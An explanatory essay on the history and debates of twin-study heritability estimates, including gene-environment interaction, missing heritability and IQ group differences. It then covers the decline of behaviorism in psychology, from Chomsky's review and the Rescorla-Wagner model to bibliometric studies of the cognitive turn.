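Researchers cannot assign people to environments at random, so most estimates of human heritability have come from twins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* sets out the usual calculation. Let *A* be the additive genetic share of the variance and *C* the share that comes from the environment twins have in common. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half, on average, of the genes that vary. If both kinds of twins have equally similar environments, the correlations between them should be

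*r*<sub>MZ</sub> = *A* + *C* for identical (monozygotic) twins, and

*r*<sub>DZ</sub> = *A*/2 + *C* for fraternal (dizygotic) twins.

Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result gives

*A* = 2(*r*<sub>MZ</sub> − *r*<sub>DZ</sub>).

If the correlation for height is 0.95 between identical twins and 0.55 between fraternal twins, the heritability is 0.80. The shared environment accounts for 0.15 of the variance, and everything that differs between identical twins, including measurement error, accounts for the remaining 0.05.

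Geneticists call this Falconer's formula, although Douglas Falconer thought it inadequate because it ignores non-additive genetic effects such as dominance, in which one copy of a gene masks the other. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026) show algebraically in *Heritability* that the formula counts the variance from dominance one and a half times in a single-gene case. The formula also overestimates heritability if parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the trait.

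In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined half a century of twin studies, covering more than 14 million pairs and nearly 18,000 traits. The average heritability was 49%. For about two-thirds of the traits, identical twins were roughly twice as similar as fraternal ones, as the simplest version of the formula predicts. The 49% figure is the closest thing to a result for Galton's comparison of nature and nurture, and it makes the two almost equal. But it averages traits as different as blood pressure and religious belief, in the populations researchers happened to study.

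### Lewontin's argument of 1974

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) that heritability estimates are no use for understanding causes. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, an observer can count how many each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each. Lewontin thought genes and environments are like the second pair, because a body needs both at every stage of its growth.

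Dividing up the variance is supposed to avoid this problem by asking only about differences. Lewontin replied that it works only if genetic and environmental effects add up, so that a change of environment does the same for everyone. He recommended studying the *norm of reaction*, the list or graph of the outcomes that one genotype (an individual's genetic make-up) produces across a range of environments. In one of his graphs, the lines for two genotypes cross. A table with invented numbers shows the same pattern:

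| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Genotype B | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the variance is 25, because every individual is 5 away from the mean. The two genotypes have the same average, and so do the two environments, so the genetic and environmental variances are both zero. All of the variance comes from *gene-environment interaction*, meaning that the effect of the genotype depends on the environment. The heritability is therefore zero, even though any individual would have differed by 10 with the other genotype in the same environment.

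Now suppose that 90% of the population lives in environment 1. Genotype A averages 11 and genotype B averages 19, so each is 4 away from the mean and the genetic variance is 16. Heritability has risen from 0 to 16/25, or 0.64, although the table is the same. If everybody lives in environment 1, heritability is 1. The total variance is still 25, so removing every difference in environment has not made individuals any more alike. Lewontin called the division of variance a local analysis for this reason. It describes one population at one time and does not show what would happen if the environments changed.

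Lewontin thought this mattered most when people used heritability to judge whether an intervention would work. Children with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, cannot process a component of ordinary protein, which damages their brains. When everyone ate ordinary food, whether a child suffered this damage depended almost entirely on genes, but since the 1950s doctors have prevented most of it with a special diet. Lewontin also pointed out that heritability includes causes most people would call social. If employers discriminate by skin colour, genes that affect skin colour will also affect income, and income will therefore count as heritable.

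Lewontin's evidence that norms of reaction cross came mainly from plants and flies. When Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky raised fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, many of the lines plotting survival against temperature crossed. Those flies carried two identical copies of a chromosome, which is unusual in nature, so they may not be typical even of flies. For complex human traits, Lewontin accepted that nobody could measure norms of reaction, because nobody can raise the same person several times. He still concluded that geneticists should give up "the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

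### Sesardic's reply

Most philosophers of biology agree with Lewontin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neven Sesardic is the best-known exception. In *Heritability and Causality*, a 1993 paper, and in a 2005 book, he argued that the critics had exaggerated real difficulties into impossibilities. A heritability estimate strictly applies to one population, but so do most measurements in social science and medicine, and researchers check whether a result holds elsewhere.

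Sesardic's reply depends on what norms of reaction are actually like. Suppose genotype A gives 10 in environment 1 and 12 in environment 2, while genotype B gives 20 and 26. Genotype and environment interact somewhat, since B gains more from the second environment. If the four combinations are equally common, the heritability is 0.88. If 90% of the population lives in environment 1, it is 0.94, and if 90% lives in environment 2, it is 0.96. Measuring heritability in any one of these populations would therefore give a good estimate for the others. Lewontin showed that norms of reaction could cross, which is not evidence that they actually do.

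High heritability is also informative about interventions, within limits. If genes account for most of the variation in a trait, and the effects of genes and environment roughly add up, then existing environmental differences do not matter much, and giving everyone the kind of home or school that some people already have will change little. A new kind of environment could still help, as the diet for phenylketonuria did. Lewontin's warning and Sesardic's point are compatible here, because heritability can be useful to an official deciding how to share out existing schools but is of very little use to a doctor looking for a treatment.

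The two men do disagree about the size of the interaction, which is a question of fact. Lewontin argued that a small interaction in one population proves little, because researchers may have sampled a narrow range of environments. This is a fair objection to any single study. It weakens as researchers study more populations, although they can never include environments that nobody has tried.

### Two camps with different questions

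In *Beyond Versus* (2014), the philosopher James Tabery traced the whole dispute to a split between two research traditions. Researchers in one measure how much of the variation in a trait each cause accounts for, while those in the other study how genes and environments produce the trait during development. Tabery dated the split to the 1930s, when Fisher argued with the biologist Lancelot Hogben about interaction between genes and environments. Fisher considered it a statistical nuisance, the variance left over after he had added up the separate effects, while Hogben found it the most interesting part because it was a sign of how organisms develop. Lewontin and the psychologist Arthur Jensen repeated much of the argument in the 1970s.

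Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, had similarly argued that Lewontin and Sesardic have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes. Lewontin wanted to trace the causal chain from DNA to protein to a working body. Dividing variance into genetic and environmental parts could not reveal that chain, and few researchers who used the method thought it could.

This explains why the two sides so often talked past each other, and it implies that much of the research could continue side by side. Some disagreement remains, however. The amount of interaction between genes and environment matters to both camps, because dividing up variation requires their effects to add up, at least roughly.

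Lei and colleagues propose a measure that includes interaction. They imagine replacing each individual's genotype with one drawn at random from the population, while keeping the environment the same. Their *counterfactual heritability* is the variance of the resulting change in the trait, divided by twice the variance of the trait. If the effects of genotype and environment simply add, it equals ordinary broad heritability. In the table with crossing lines, the new genotype differs from the old one half the time, and then changes the outcome by 10, up or down. The variance of the change and twice the variance of the trait are both 50, so the counterfactual heritability is 1.

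Exchanging environments instead of genotypes also gives a value of 1. Genes and environment would then each account for all of the variation, so these numbers cannot be the shares of a total that Galton wanted.

The drawback is that no one can observe the same individual with two genotypes. If researchers did not record the environments in the table, they would see that half of each genotype scored 10 and half scored 20, just as they would if genes had no effect and the scores were due to chance alone. Lei and colleagues can therefore only calculate upper and lower limits, which are closer together when researchers have measured the relevant parts of the environment. They also show that the result depends on where the second genotype comes from. If the same parents could have produced it, the result in their simple twin model is half the usual twin estimate, because siblings differ less than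 strangers do.

### The serotonin-transporter study and its failure

In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported what looked like a clear human case of gene-environment interaction. They had followed 847 New Zealanders from childhood and examined a gene that affects how the brain recycles serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The gene has a short and a long version. Among people who had been through at least four stressful events in their early twenties, 33% of those with a short version became depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long ones. Among people who had been through none, the gene made little difference.

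The result appealed to both camps because it quantified an interaction and suggested a mechanism. Hundreds of researchers followed it up, with mixed results. In 2009 Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with about 14,000 people and found no interaction. Defenders responded by citing brain scans and monkey experiments, and said that the studies that found no interaction had often measured stress badly. The dispute fits Tabery's diagnosis, since the critics relied on statistical replication and the defenders on biology.

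Studies with larger samples have not supported the original claim. In 2018 Robert Culverhouse and colleagues analysed data on nearly 39,000 people, following a plan they had published in advance, and found no good evidence for the claim. A year later Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that researchers had linked to depression, in samples of up to 443,000 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random, whether or not the analysis took stress into account.

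The most likely reason is that single genetic variants have tiny effects on traits like depression, so 847 people were far too few to detect such an effect. This failure is evidence against choosing one gene and looking for its interactions in a small sample. It is weaker evidence against interaction in general, which may involve thousands of variants at once. But it did remove the best example Lewontin's supporters had of interaction in a human psychological trait.

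### Genes that act through parents

Another discovery has held up better, and it is harder to classify as either nature or nurture. Each parent passes on half of their genetic variants to a child. The other half cannot affect the child's body directly, but it can affect the child through how the parent behaves.

In 2018 Augustine Kong and colleagues used the fact that parents pass on only half of their genetic variants to study about 21,000 Icelanders and their parents. They combined many variants that earlier research had weakly linked to years of schooling into a score. A score based on the variants parents had not passed on still predicted the child's schooling, about 30% as strongly as one based on the variants they had. Kong's group called this genetic nurture. Part of the 30% may instead arise because people tend to marry partners with similar education, which makes the two halves of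 a parent's variants resemble each other.

A parent's genes are part of the child's environment. They also resemble the child's own genes, so methods that compare unrelated people count some of this environmental influence as heritability. This is a case of correlation between genes and environments, which Fisher's simple sum leaves out. William Dickens and James Flynn had described another in 2001, using basketball as an example. Tall, athletic children get more practice and better coaching, so identical twins raised apart may both become good players. A twin study would attribute all of their skill to genes, although much of it came from coaching.

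### Missing heritability

Once researchers could read DNA cheaply, they expected to find the genes behind the twin estimates. They compared hundreds of thousands of common variants, each a difference in a single DNA letter, across large groups of people. Each variant linked to cognitive ability explained less than 0.04% of the variation. All the common variants together gave a heritability for IQ of no more than 25%, compared with 50% to 70% from twin and family studies. From 2008 people called this gap "missing heritability". Either the missing heritability was in rare variants the tests did not cover, or the twin estimates were too high.

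In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (2026, first published online in November 2025), Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues looked for the rare variants. They used the complete DNA sequences of 347,630 unrelated British people to test whether those who shared slightly more DNA were also slightly more alike. They also estimated heritability from pairs of relatives in the same database. Averaged over 34 traits, the estimate from unrelated people was 88% of the estimate from relatives. Common variants accounted for 68 of those percentage points and rare variants for 20.

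| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from DNA sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Educational attainment | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Fluid intelligence score | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Number of children | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* describes how both sides claimed victory. People who favour genetic explanations stressed that most of the missing heritability had been found, and their opponents that there had been less of it to find. Heritability estimates from relatives average about a third across the 34 traits, well below the 50% to 60% that twin studies usually give for common traits.

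The geneticist Sasha Gusev made the second case in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, published in The Infinitesimal. He relies mainly on *within-family* studies. Siblings share half their DNA on average, but some pairs share closer to 40% and others closer to 60%, so researchers can test whether the pairs who share more are also more alike. Chance decides how much each pair shares, so differences between neighbourhoods or social classes cannot produce the result. A related method compares people from different families while accounting for their parents' genes. In separate studies of 14 traits each, both methods gave an average heritability of about 30%. Gusev concludes that twin studies overstate heritability by a factor of about two.

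The case is strongest for education. In the British data, estimates for education and intelligence fell from between 48% and 61% to about a third as the researchers adjusted for ancestry and place of birth, while the estimate for height hardly changed. People from the same district share schools and job prospects as well as ancestors. The largest within-family study of education, with about 80,000 pairs of siblings, produced an estimate of 7.6%. The margin of error ranges from below zero to about 26%, and even the upper end is far below most twin estimates.

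For other traits the gap is harder to explain. Astral Codex Ten objects that twin studies also give higher figures for traits like white blood cell counts, and it is not obvious how upbringing would make identical twins' blood more alike than fraternal twins'. People do not choose partners by blood count either. Interactions might account for some of the difference. For body mass index, the within-family figure from siblings is 39% to 55%, while methods that leave out interactions give around 30%. The comparisons also use different people in different countries. Gusev would like researchers to apply all the methods to one large group, which nobody has yet done.

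### Lifespan at 25% and at 55%

A lifespan study from January 2026 is close to a real example of the calculation in which heritability rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Twin studies had usually put the heritability of lifespan at 20% to 25%. Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues, in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%*, pointed out that most of those twins grew up when infections and accidents killed many more people. If one identical twin dies of cholera at 30 and the other of old age at 85, their genes seem to matter little.

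The researchers built a mathematical model of death rates, fitted it to Danish and Swedish twins, and then set the risk of death from outside causes to zero. The heritability estimate rose to about 55%. They also had some direct evidence from Swedish twins born between 1900 and 1935. Deaths from outside causes fell by a factor of three from the earliest group to the latest, and uncorrected heritability roughly doubled.

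Kaare Christensen, who studies Danish twins, told Scientific American (*How long you live may depend much more on your genes*) that the old and new figures do not conflict, because they measure different things. Dynomight, in *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined*, complains that the higher figure comes from simulated twins in a world without outside causes of death. The demographer Tim Riffe adds that the study treats these causes as a constant background risk, while demographers usually define them differently.

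A further technical objection is that the model leaves out the possibility that a tendency to die of infections or accidents runs in families. In simulations, *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability* (2026) puts the resulting overestimate at about 9 percentage points. Even with that correction, the estimate would be well above 25%. The lower figure describes Scandinavians born around 1900, and the higher one is a better guide for people in rich countries now, few of whom die young from outside causes. Neither figure measures how much of an individual's lifespan is due to genes.

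### Why the dispute continues over intelligence and group differences

Researchers can now measure part of what Galton asked about, namely how much of the variation in a trait is associated with differences in DNA within one population and its present range of environments. For height in Britain, most of it is. Estimates for intelligence are still far apart. The British figure of 33% comes from a short test on which the same person scores rather differently on different days, and correcting for this raises it to about 55%. The only within-family estimate from siblings is 75%, with a wide margin of error. Studies of education suggest that the British figure may still include some effects of place and family.

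These numbers attract more attention because people use them to explain differences between groups. In 1969 Jensen argued that IQ was about 80% heritable, and that the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans was therefore too large for environmental causes to explain. *Diversity and its causes* recounts Lewontin's attack on this inference. In Lewontin's best-known example, from 1970, a gardener takes two handfuls of seed from the same mixed bag, sows one in rich soil and the other in poor soil, and treats all the plants within each plot alike. Within each plot, every difference in height is genetic, so the heritability is 1. The difference between the plots is entirely due to the soil.

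Jensen had a more careful version of the argument, which Sesardic has defended. IQ tests are scaled to a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225. If heritability is 0.8, the environmental variance is 45, a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. To explain a gap of 15 points, the average environments of the two groups would have to be more than two environmental standard deviations apart, which Jensen thought implausible. If heritability is 0.4, they would have to be about 1.3 apart. The size of the heritability therefore affects the argument, which is one reason people dispute it so strongly.

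But the calculation assumes that groups differ in the same kinds of environment that vary within them. Discrimination that affects every member of a group adds nothing to the variance inside that group, just as the soil adds nothing to the variance inside a plot. There is also direct evidence that environments can change average scores substantially. In many countries, average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, or 15 points in fifty years, far too fast for genes to have changed. Dickens and Flynn devised their basketball example to explain how a trait can be highly heritable and still respond this strongly to the environment.

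The scientific consensus is that genetic differences do not explain the gaps in average IQ scores between racial groups. A minority disagrees, and the new DNA methods are poorly suited to persuading them. Comparisons between populations mix the effects of ancestry with those of history, wealth and schooling, even more than comparisons between British districts do. Within-family studies avoid that problem by comparing siblings, so their results do not apply directly to differences between groups.

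The argument also continues because it bears on policy. Jensen opened his 1969 article by saying that extra schooling for poor children had apparently failed, and his readers took the heritability of IQ as the explanation. Each side has since had reason to set a high standard for the other's evidence, as Muller and Dobzhansky did when they argued about fallout. Yet both sides tend to overestimate how much heritability settles about policy. As the economist Arthur Goldberger pointed out in 1979, people with poor eyesight can buy glasses even if the condition is largely genetic. To find out whether a school programme raises scores, researchers have to try it on some children and compare them with others, which they can do without knowing the heritability of IQ.

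## The decline of behaviorism in psychology

The American psychologist John B. Watson founded behaviorism, a movement to make psychology the study of behavior instead of the mind. He later boasted, in the 1920s, that he could train any healthy infant to become a doctor, a merchant or a thief, whatever its ancestry. The word "behaviorism" covered a method, several theories of learning and a philosophy, which did not all end in the same way. In the usual account, which treats them as one, behaviorists dominated American psychology until a "cognitive revolution" around 1960, when psychologists went back to studying memory, attention and thought.

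### A method, a theory and a philosophy

Watson's 1913 manifesto was mainly about method. He wanted psychologists to give up introspection, in which people reported on their own experience, and to use only evidence that anyone could check. Many psychologists had already moved that way. Leahey (1992), in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, notes that nobody at the American Psychological Association's 1910 meeting defended the old definition of psychology as the study of consciousness.

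From the 1930s, Clark Hull and Edward Tolman developed rival theories of learning. Hull thought animals acquire habits, which are links between a stimulus and a response that grow stronger when a reward follows. He calculated the strength of a response by multiplying habit by drive, such as hunger, so a well-trained rat that has just eaten will not run for food. Tolman thought rats learn what leads to what and form a kind of map. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze with no food in it for ten days. Once the researchers put food at the end, these rats almost immediately made as few errors as rats that had found food there all along.

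B. F. Skinner, who studied rats pressing levers, distrusted theories about what happens inside the animal. He looked for the consequences that make an action more frequent, which he called reinforcement. In his philosophy of *radical behaviorism*, thoughts and feelings are things people do in private, and psychologists must explain them by a person's history and circumstances, like any other behavior. On this view, saying that somebody drank because they were thirsty explains little unless one also knows what made them thirsty.

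*The Birth of Psychological Behaviorism* attributes the movement's unity to social and institutional sources and finds little conceptual cohesion in it. An objection to one behaviorist position could therefore leave the others unaffected.

### Lashley, the Brelands and Garcia

Karl Lashley, once a strict behaviorist, attacked the theory that each movement in a sequence triggers the next. In a 1948 talk, published in 1951, he pointed out that a pianist's fingers may make sixteen strokes a second, too fast for the sensation of one stroke to prompt the next. He also read his audience a sentence about "rapid righting with his uninjured hand". Listeners take the second word to be "writing" until they hear about a capsized canoe at the end. Lashley concluded that the brain organises such sequences as wholes.

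Lashley's evidence was a serious problem for theories that built complex behaviour from chains of reflexes, but it was compatible with Watson's method because it consisted of speeds and errors that anyone could measure. Skinner could treat a practised run of notes as a single response, but that would not explain how people produce sentences they have never said before.

Keller and Marian Breland had worked with Skinner before they started a business training animals for shows and advertisements. In "The Misbehavior of Organisms" (1961), they described a raccoon that learned to put a coin in a box for food. When they gave it two coins, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time, dipped them into the box and pulled them out, as raccoons do when they wash food. Pigs that had learned to carry wooden coins began to drop and root at them. These habits delayed the food, so they should have weakened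 under reinforcement, but they grew stronger.

The Brelands rejected the assumption that an animal can learn any response about equally well. Skinner replied in 1966 that no reputable student of animal behaviour had ever believed this. Perhaps nobody had stated it so plainly, but psychologists who drew general laws of learning from rats and pigeons in boxes had largely relied on it.

Also in 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that the same is true of cues. They gave rats flavoured water and set off a light and a clicking noise whenever the rats drank. They then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats made ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. Other experiments showed that rats could learn to avoid a flavour even if the illness came an hour or more later, although most theorists had thought that cue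 and consequence must be close together in time. These results refuted the claim that any cue can become a signal for any consequence. But the rats had still learned by conditioning, and theorists could accommodate the results by letting the speed of learning depend on which cue was paired with which consequence.

### Chomsky's review and MacCorquodale's reply

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech with the principles he had found in the laboratory. The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959 and argued that its terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. Skinner had written that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky replied that the person might equally have said that it was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner would then have named a different property as the stimulus,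 but only after hearing the remark, so this kind of explanation can fit any remark without predicting it.

Chomsky also argued that children learn grammar quickly without the careful reinforcement that Skinner's account seems to need. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported some support for this from recordings of three children. They found that the parents' approval depended on whether what the child said was true, not on whether it was grammatical.

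No behaviorist published a thorough reply to Chomsky's review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* until Kenneth MacCorquodale did in 1970. He complained that Chomsky had attributed other behaviorists' ideas to Skinner, such as Hull's theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive. He also argued that Skinner had offered a hypothesis that researchers could test by varying what the speaker sees, the listener and the speaker's history, and that Chomsky had no data against it. Chomsky replied that he needed none, because Skinner's claims were plainly false if taken literally and empty if taken loosely.

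MacCorquodale was right that Chomsky had mixed several theories together. But he was defending a promise of future experiments, and by 1970 Skinner's followers had done few on ordinary speech. Chomsky's review therefore did the most damage to Skinner's extension of his principles to language, and very little to his work on rats and pigeons. It didn't refute Skinner's philosophy, but it made it look much less useful.

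### Computers as a respectable inner life

Computers made it easier to take inner processes seriously. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic. It stored symbols, searched for steps and pursued goals, all through mechanisms that could be explained. Information theory, which measures a message by how many alternatives it rules out, gave psychologists a way to measure how much a person can take in. George Miller applied it to the limits of memory and judgement in a famous paper, also published in 1956.

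Skinner had objected that explanations based on inner states are usually empty. A working computer program was a good answer, because its inner states are specific enough to yield predictions. But psychologists still judged such programs by their output, much as Alan Turing had proposed to judge machines by their conversation. Leahey quotes the cognitive psychologist George Mandler as saying that he had no direct access to other people's experience, only to their behaviour, and that "in that sense, everybody is a behaviorist today".

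### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

Experimenters kept studying conditioning after 1960 and replaced its central principle, that an animal connects two events because they occur together. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock. He then repeatedly gave them the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. When he tested the light alone, the rats showed almost no fear of it. Rats trained only with the noise and light together were very afraid of the light, although it had preceded the shock equally often for both groups. Kamin called this *blocking* and suggested that animals learn only when something surprises them.

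In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this idea into a formula. Each cue has a strength *V*, and after each trial the strength of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*V* = *k*(λ − *V*<sub>total</sub>),

where λ is the most strength the reward or shock can support, *V*<sub>total</sub> is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and *k* sets the speed of learning. The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what happened and what the cues together predicted.

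Suppose λ is 100 and *k* is 0.2. When a tone is followed by food, the tone's associative strength rises from 0 to 20 on the first trial, to 36 on the second and eventually to almost 100. If a light is then added to the tone, their combined strength is already close to 100, so the error is close to 0 and the light gains almost nothing. If the two cues had appeared together from the start, each would have gained 20 on the first trial and 12 on the second, and each would have ended near 50.

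The rule also makes surprising predictions. If the tone and light each reach 100 separately and then appear together with the usual food, the total is 200 and the error is −100. Each cue should lose 20 on the first trial, even though food still follows. Experiments confirmed this too. But the rule does not explain why animals are slow to learn about a cue that they have often met with no consequence. The cue's strength is 0 and nothing follows it, so the error is 0 and the rule predicts no effect.

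The Rescorla-Wagner model shares with Hull's theory the idea that associative strengths grow towards a limit, and with Tolman's the idea that animals learn what to expect. Its predictions are the same whether *V*, the quantity that changes with learning, is called an association or an expectation.

### From conditioning to dopamine

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it has trouble with chains of cues. If a tone already signals food and a light then comes before the tone, with no food, animals often start responding to the light. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed *temporal-difference learning*, which updates predictions from moment to moment. Its error is

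δ = *r* + γ*V*<sub>next</sub> − *V*<sub>now</sub>,

where *r* is the reward that has just arrived, the two *V*s are the predictions of future reward before and after, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1, the tone is worth 1 and the light is worth 0, then the step from light to tone gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The light gains value although no food has arrived. Gerald Tesauro used the method in the early 1990s to train a backgammon program that came close to the best human players.

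At about the same time, Wolfram Schultz was recording the activity of cells in monkeys' brains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the juice failed to come, they fell briefly silent at the moment it was due.

In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matches the temporal-difference error. If the juice counts as a reward of 1, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 when the juice is unexpected, 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the monkey fully expects it, and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when the expected juice doesn't arrive.

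Researchers then used blocking as a test. In 2001 Schultz's group found that dopamine cells responded little to a blocked cue. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated these cells in rats at the moment when a fully expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the second cue, which is good evidence that the signal drives learning rather than merely accompanying it. Some researchers dispute the temporal-difference account. In 2022, for example, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to work out what caused it, instead of predicting future rewards.

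### Behaviorism as a treatment

Applied behavior analysis, the use of reinforcement to change everyday behavior, also survived, mainly in schools and in work with autistic children. In 1987 Ivar Lovaas reported on 19 young autistic children who had received about 40 hours a week of one-to-one training. Nine of them later completed an ordinary first grade and had normal IQ scores, compared with one of 40 children in the comparison groups. But Lovaas had not assigned the children at random, and his staff sometimes used punishment. A Cochrane review in 2018 found only five suitable studies of such programs, one of them randomized, and only weak evidence of benefit. Some autistic adults object that therapists have trained children to suppress harmless habits.

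Some of these therapists still use the book that Chomsky reviewed. Following Skinner, they teach a child to ask for a biscuit and to name one as separate skills.

### What the counts show

*Changes in Modern Psychology* (Friman and colleagues, 1993) tested the belief that cognitive psychology was displacing behaviorism and psychoanalysis. It counted citations to each school's leading journals and found that cognitive psychology was growing but had not eclipsed the other two. *An empirical analysis of trends in psychology* (Robins, Gosling and Craik, 1999) found that cognitive psychology had overtaken behaviorism. It searched four prominent general journals and dissertations for words typical of each school, such as "conditioning", and counted how often the general journals cited each school's own journals. According to *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* (American Scientist, 1998),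 which used the same measures, cognitive psychology took the lead in about 1971 by subject matter and in about 1979 by citations. Behaviorism revived briefly in 1992, but only because of articles in memory of Skinner.

The two studies used the same four behaviorist journals, three of which deal with therapy or other applications. Therapists kept citing these journals while authors in the general journals did not, which probably explains most of the conflict. *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties* (Spear, 2007) found two behavior therapy journals and no cognitive ones among the 25 journals that a leading clinical journal cited most in 2004. Even this may overstate behaviorism's strength, because by then many behavior therapists also worked on their patients' thoughts.

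Spear also doubts that cognitive psychology became dominant. In 1995, its best year by Robins and colleagues' measure, only 344 of the 16,727 items cited in the general journals (about 2%) came from the four cognitive journals, though cognitive psychologists also published elsewhere. Words typical of behaviorism became more common in psychology articles until about 1970, which would be surprising if behaviorists had dominated the field since the 1920s.

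Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, analyzed 119,278 articles from 1920 to 1970. They had a program group the roughly 200 most-cited authors of each decade by how often other authors cited them together, rather than deciding themselves who was a behaviorist. The groups that contained the well-known behaviorists never made up more than 28% of these authors. In every decade another group was larger, usually the psychologists who measured intelligence and personality. The behaviorists' share was as high in the 1960s as in the 1940s.

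These groups are approximate, since authors who criticised behaviorism could end up in the same group as those they criticised. Citations also do not measure every kind of influence. Braat and colleagues acknowledge that behaviorists may have set the direction of research for people who seldom cited them, and suggest studying textbooks and dissertations as well.

Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues (2023), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, extended the method to 1990. They repeated the analysis with different numbers of authors, which gives a range for each group's share of citations.

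| Period | Behaviorist group | Cognitive group |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14–21% | None |
| 1956–60 | 15–37% | None |
| 1961–65 | 20–38% | 13–18% |
| 1966–70 | 20–23% | 13–28% |
| 1971–75 | 19–25% | 16–26% |
| 1976–80 | 11–21% | 21–26% |
| 1981–85 | 7–11% | 21–29% |
| 1986–90 | 5–9% | 23–33% |

For about ten years, as cognitive psychology grew, psychoanalysts and mental testers lost ground but behaviorists lost little. The behaviorists' share fell sharply only after 1975. By the late 1980s, the few behaviorists left among the 200 most-cited authors, including Skinner and Rescorla, no longer formed their own group, and the program placed them with the cognitive psychologists.

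### Leahey's case that the revolution is a myth

Leahey compares the change with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which a field that shares one framework meets puzzles it cannot solve and, after a crisis, adopts another. He argues that behaviorists had no shared framework to overthrow, since they disagreed about whether to use unobserved variables and what such variables stood for. There was also no short crisis, since the dates people give for the revolution run from 1948 to 1971. The change was not international either. When Miller attacked behaviorism in a talk at Oxford in 1963, he puzzled his audience, and he later learned that England had only three behaviorists, none of whom had come.

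Leahey thinks psychologists began to see a revolution only after reading Kuhn's 1962 book. James Jenkins, who ran a learning research centre in Minnesota, recalled that everybody there carried a copy.

Part of this argument is about the word "revolution", and a slower change would still be large. Leahey's more substantial claim is that cognitive psychologists continued the behaviourists' project of predicting and explaining behaviour, with computers as a new source of ideas. The claim is convincing for Watson's method and fairly convincing for the followers of Hull, who already wrote about unseen responses inside the animal. It is less convincing for Skinner, who rejected explanations based on inner processing until he died in 1990.

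### Evidence, generations and interest

The main experimental evidence against the behaviorists' learning theories appeared between 1948 and 1966, about ten years before their share of citations collapsed. Citations always lag behind opinion, but if evidence alone had caused the decline, it would probably have come sooner. The participants' recollections also suggest that evidence was not the only cause. Bernard Baars interviewed many of them for a 1986 book, and Leahey notes that almost all praised good experiments, yet none described a puzzle that had defeated the behaviorists. The participants mostly used their experiments to persuade others of a view they already held themselves.

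Engelen and colleagues' figures on age give some support to generational replacement. In 1961–65 the 25 most-cited behaviorists and the 25 most-cited cognitive psychologists had almost the same median age, about 47. In the next five years, the median rose to 51.5 for the behaviorists and fell to about 43 for the cognitive psychologists. Psychologists trained as behaviorists also seem to have kept to behaviorism after it went out of fashion, since in the 1980s behaviorists had a larger share among less-cited authors than among the most famous. But several founders of cognitive psychology, including Miller, had begun as behaviorists and changed their minds. The ages also don't explain why younger people preferred cognitive psychology. They may have found the evidence persuasive, or they may just have been more interested in computers than in experiments on rats.

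Contrary evidence best explains why psychologists gave up the idea that a few laws cover all learning, whatever the animal, cue or response. Skinner's philosophy mostly ended in what McMullin called abandonment. Psychologists lost interest in it, although no experiment had refuted it. Those who could build and test models of memory had little reason to care whether explanations could legitimately appeal to inner states. A new generation of psychologists then made this loss of interest hard to reverse.

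Psychologists also dropped the question of what a rat learns in a maze, although it had an answer. Hull's followers thought the rat learns which way to turn, while Tolman's thought it learns where the food is. Dozens of experiments gave mixed results, and by about 1960 the dispute had ended in exhaustion. In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food in a cross-shaped maze and then started them from the opposite side. After a week of training, most went to where the food had been, but after two weeks most made the turn they had practised, which now took them the wrong way. When Packard and McGaugh numbed the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain, the rats trained for two weeks went to the right place again, so they had still known where it was.

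## Turing's substitute for the question "Can machines think?"

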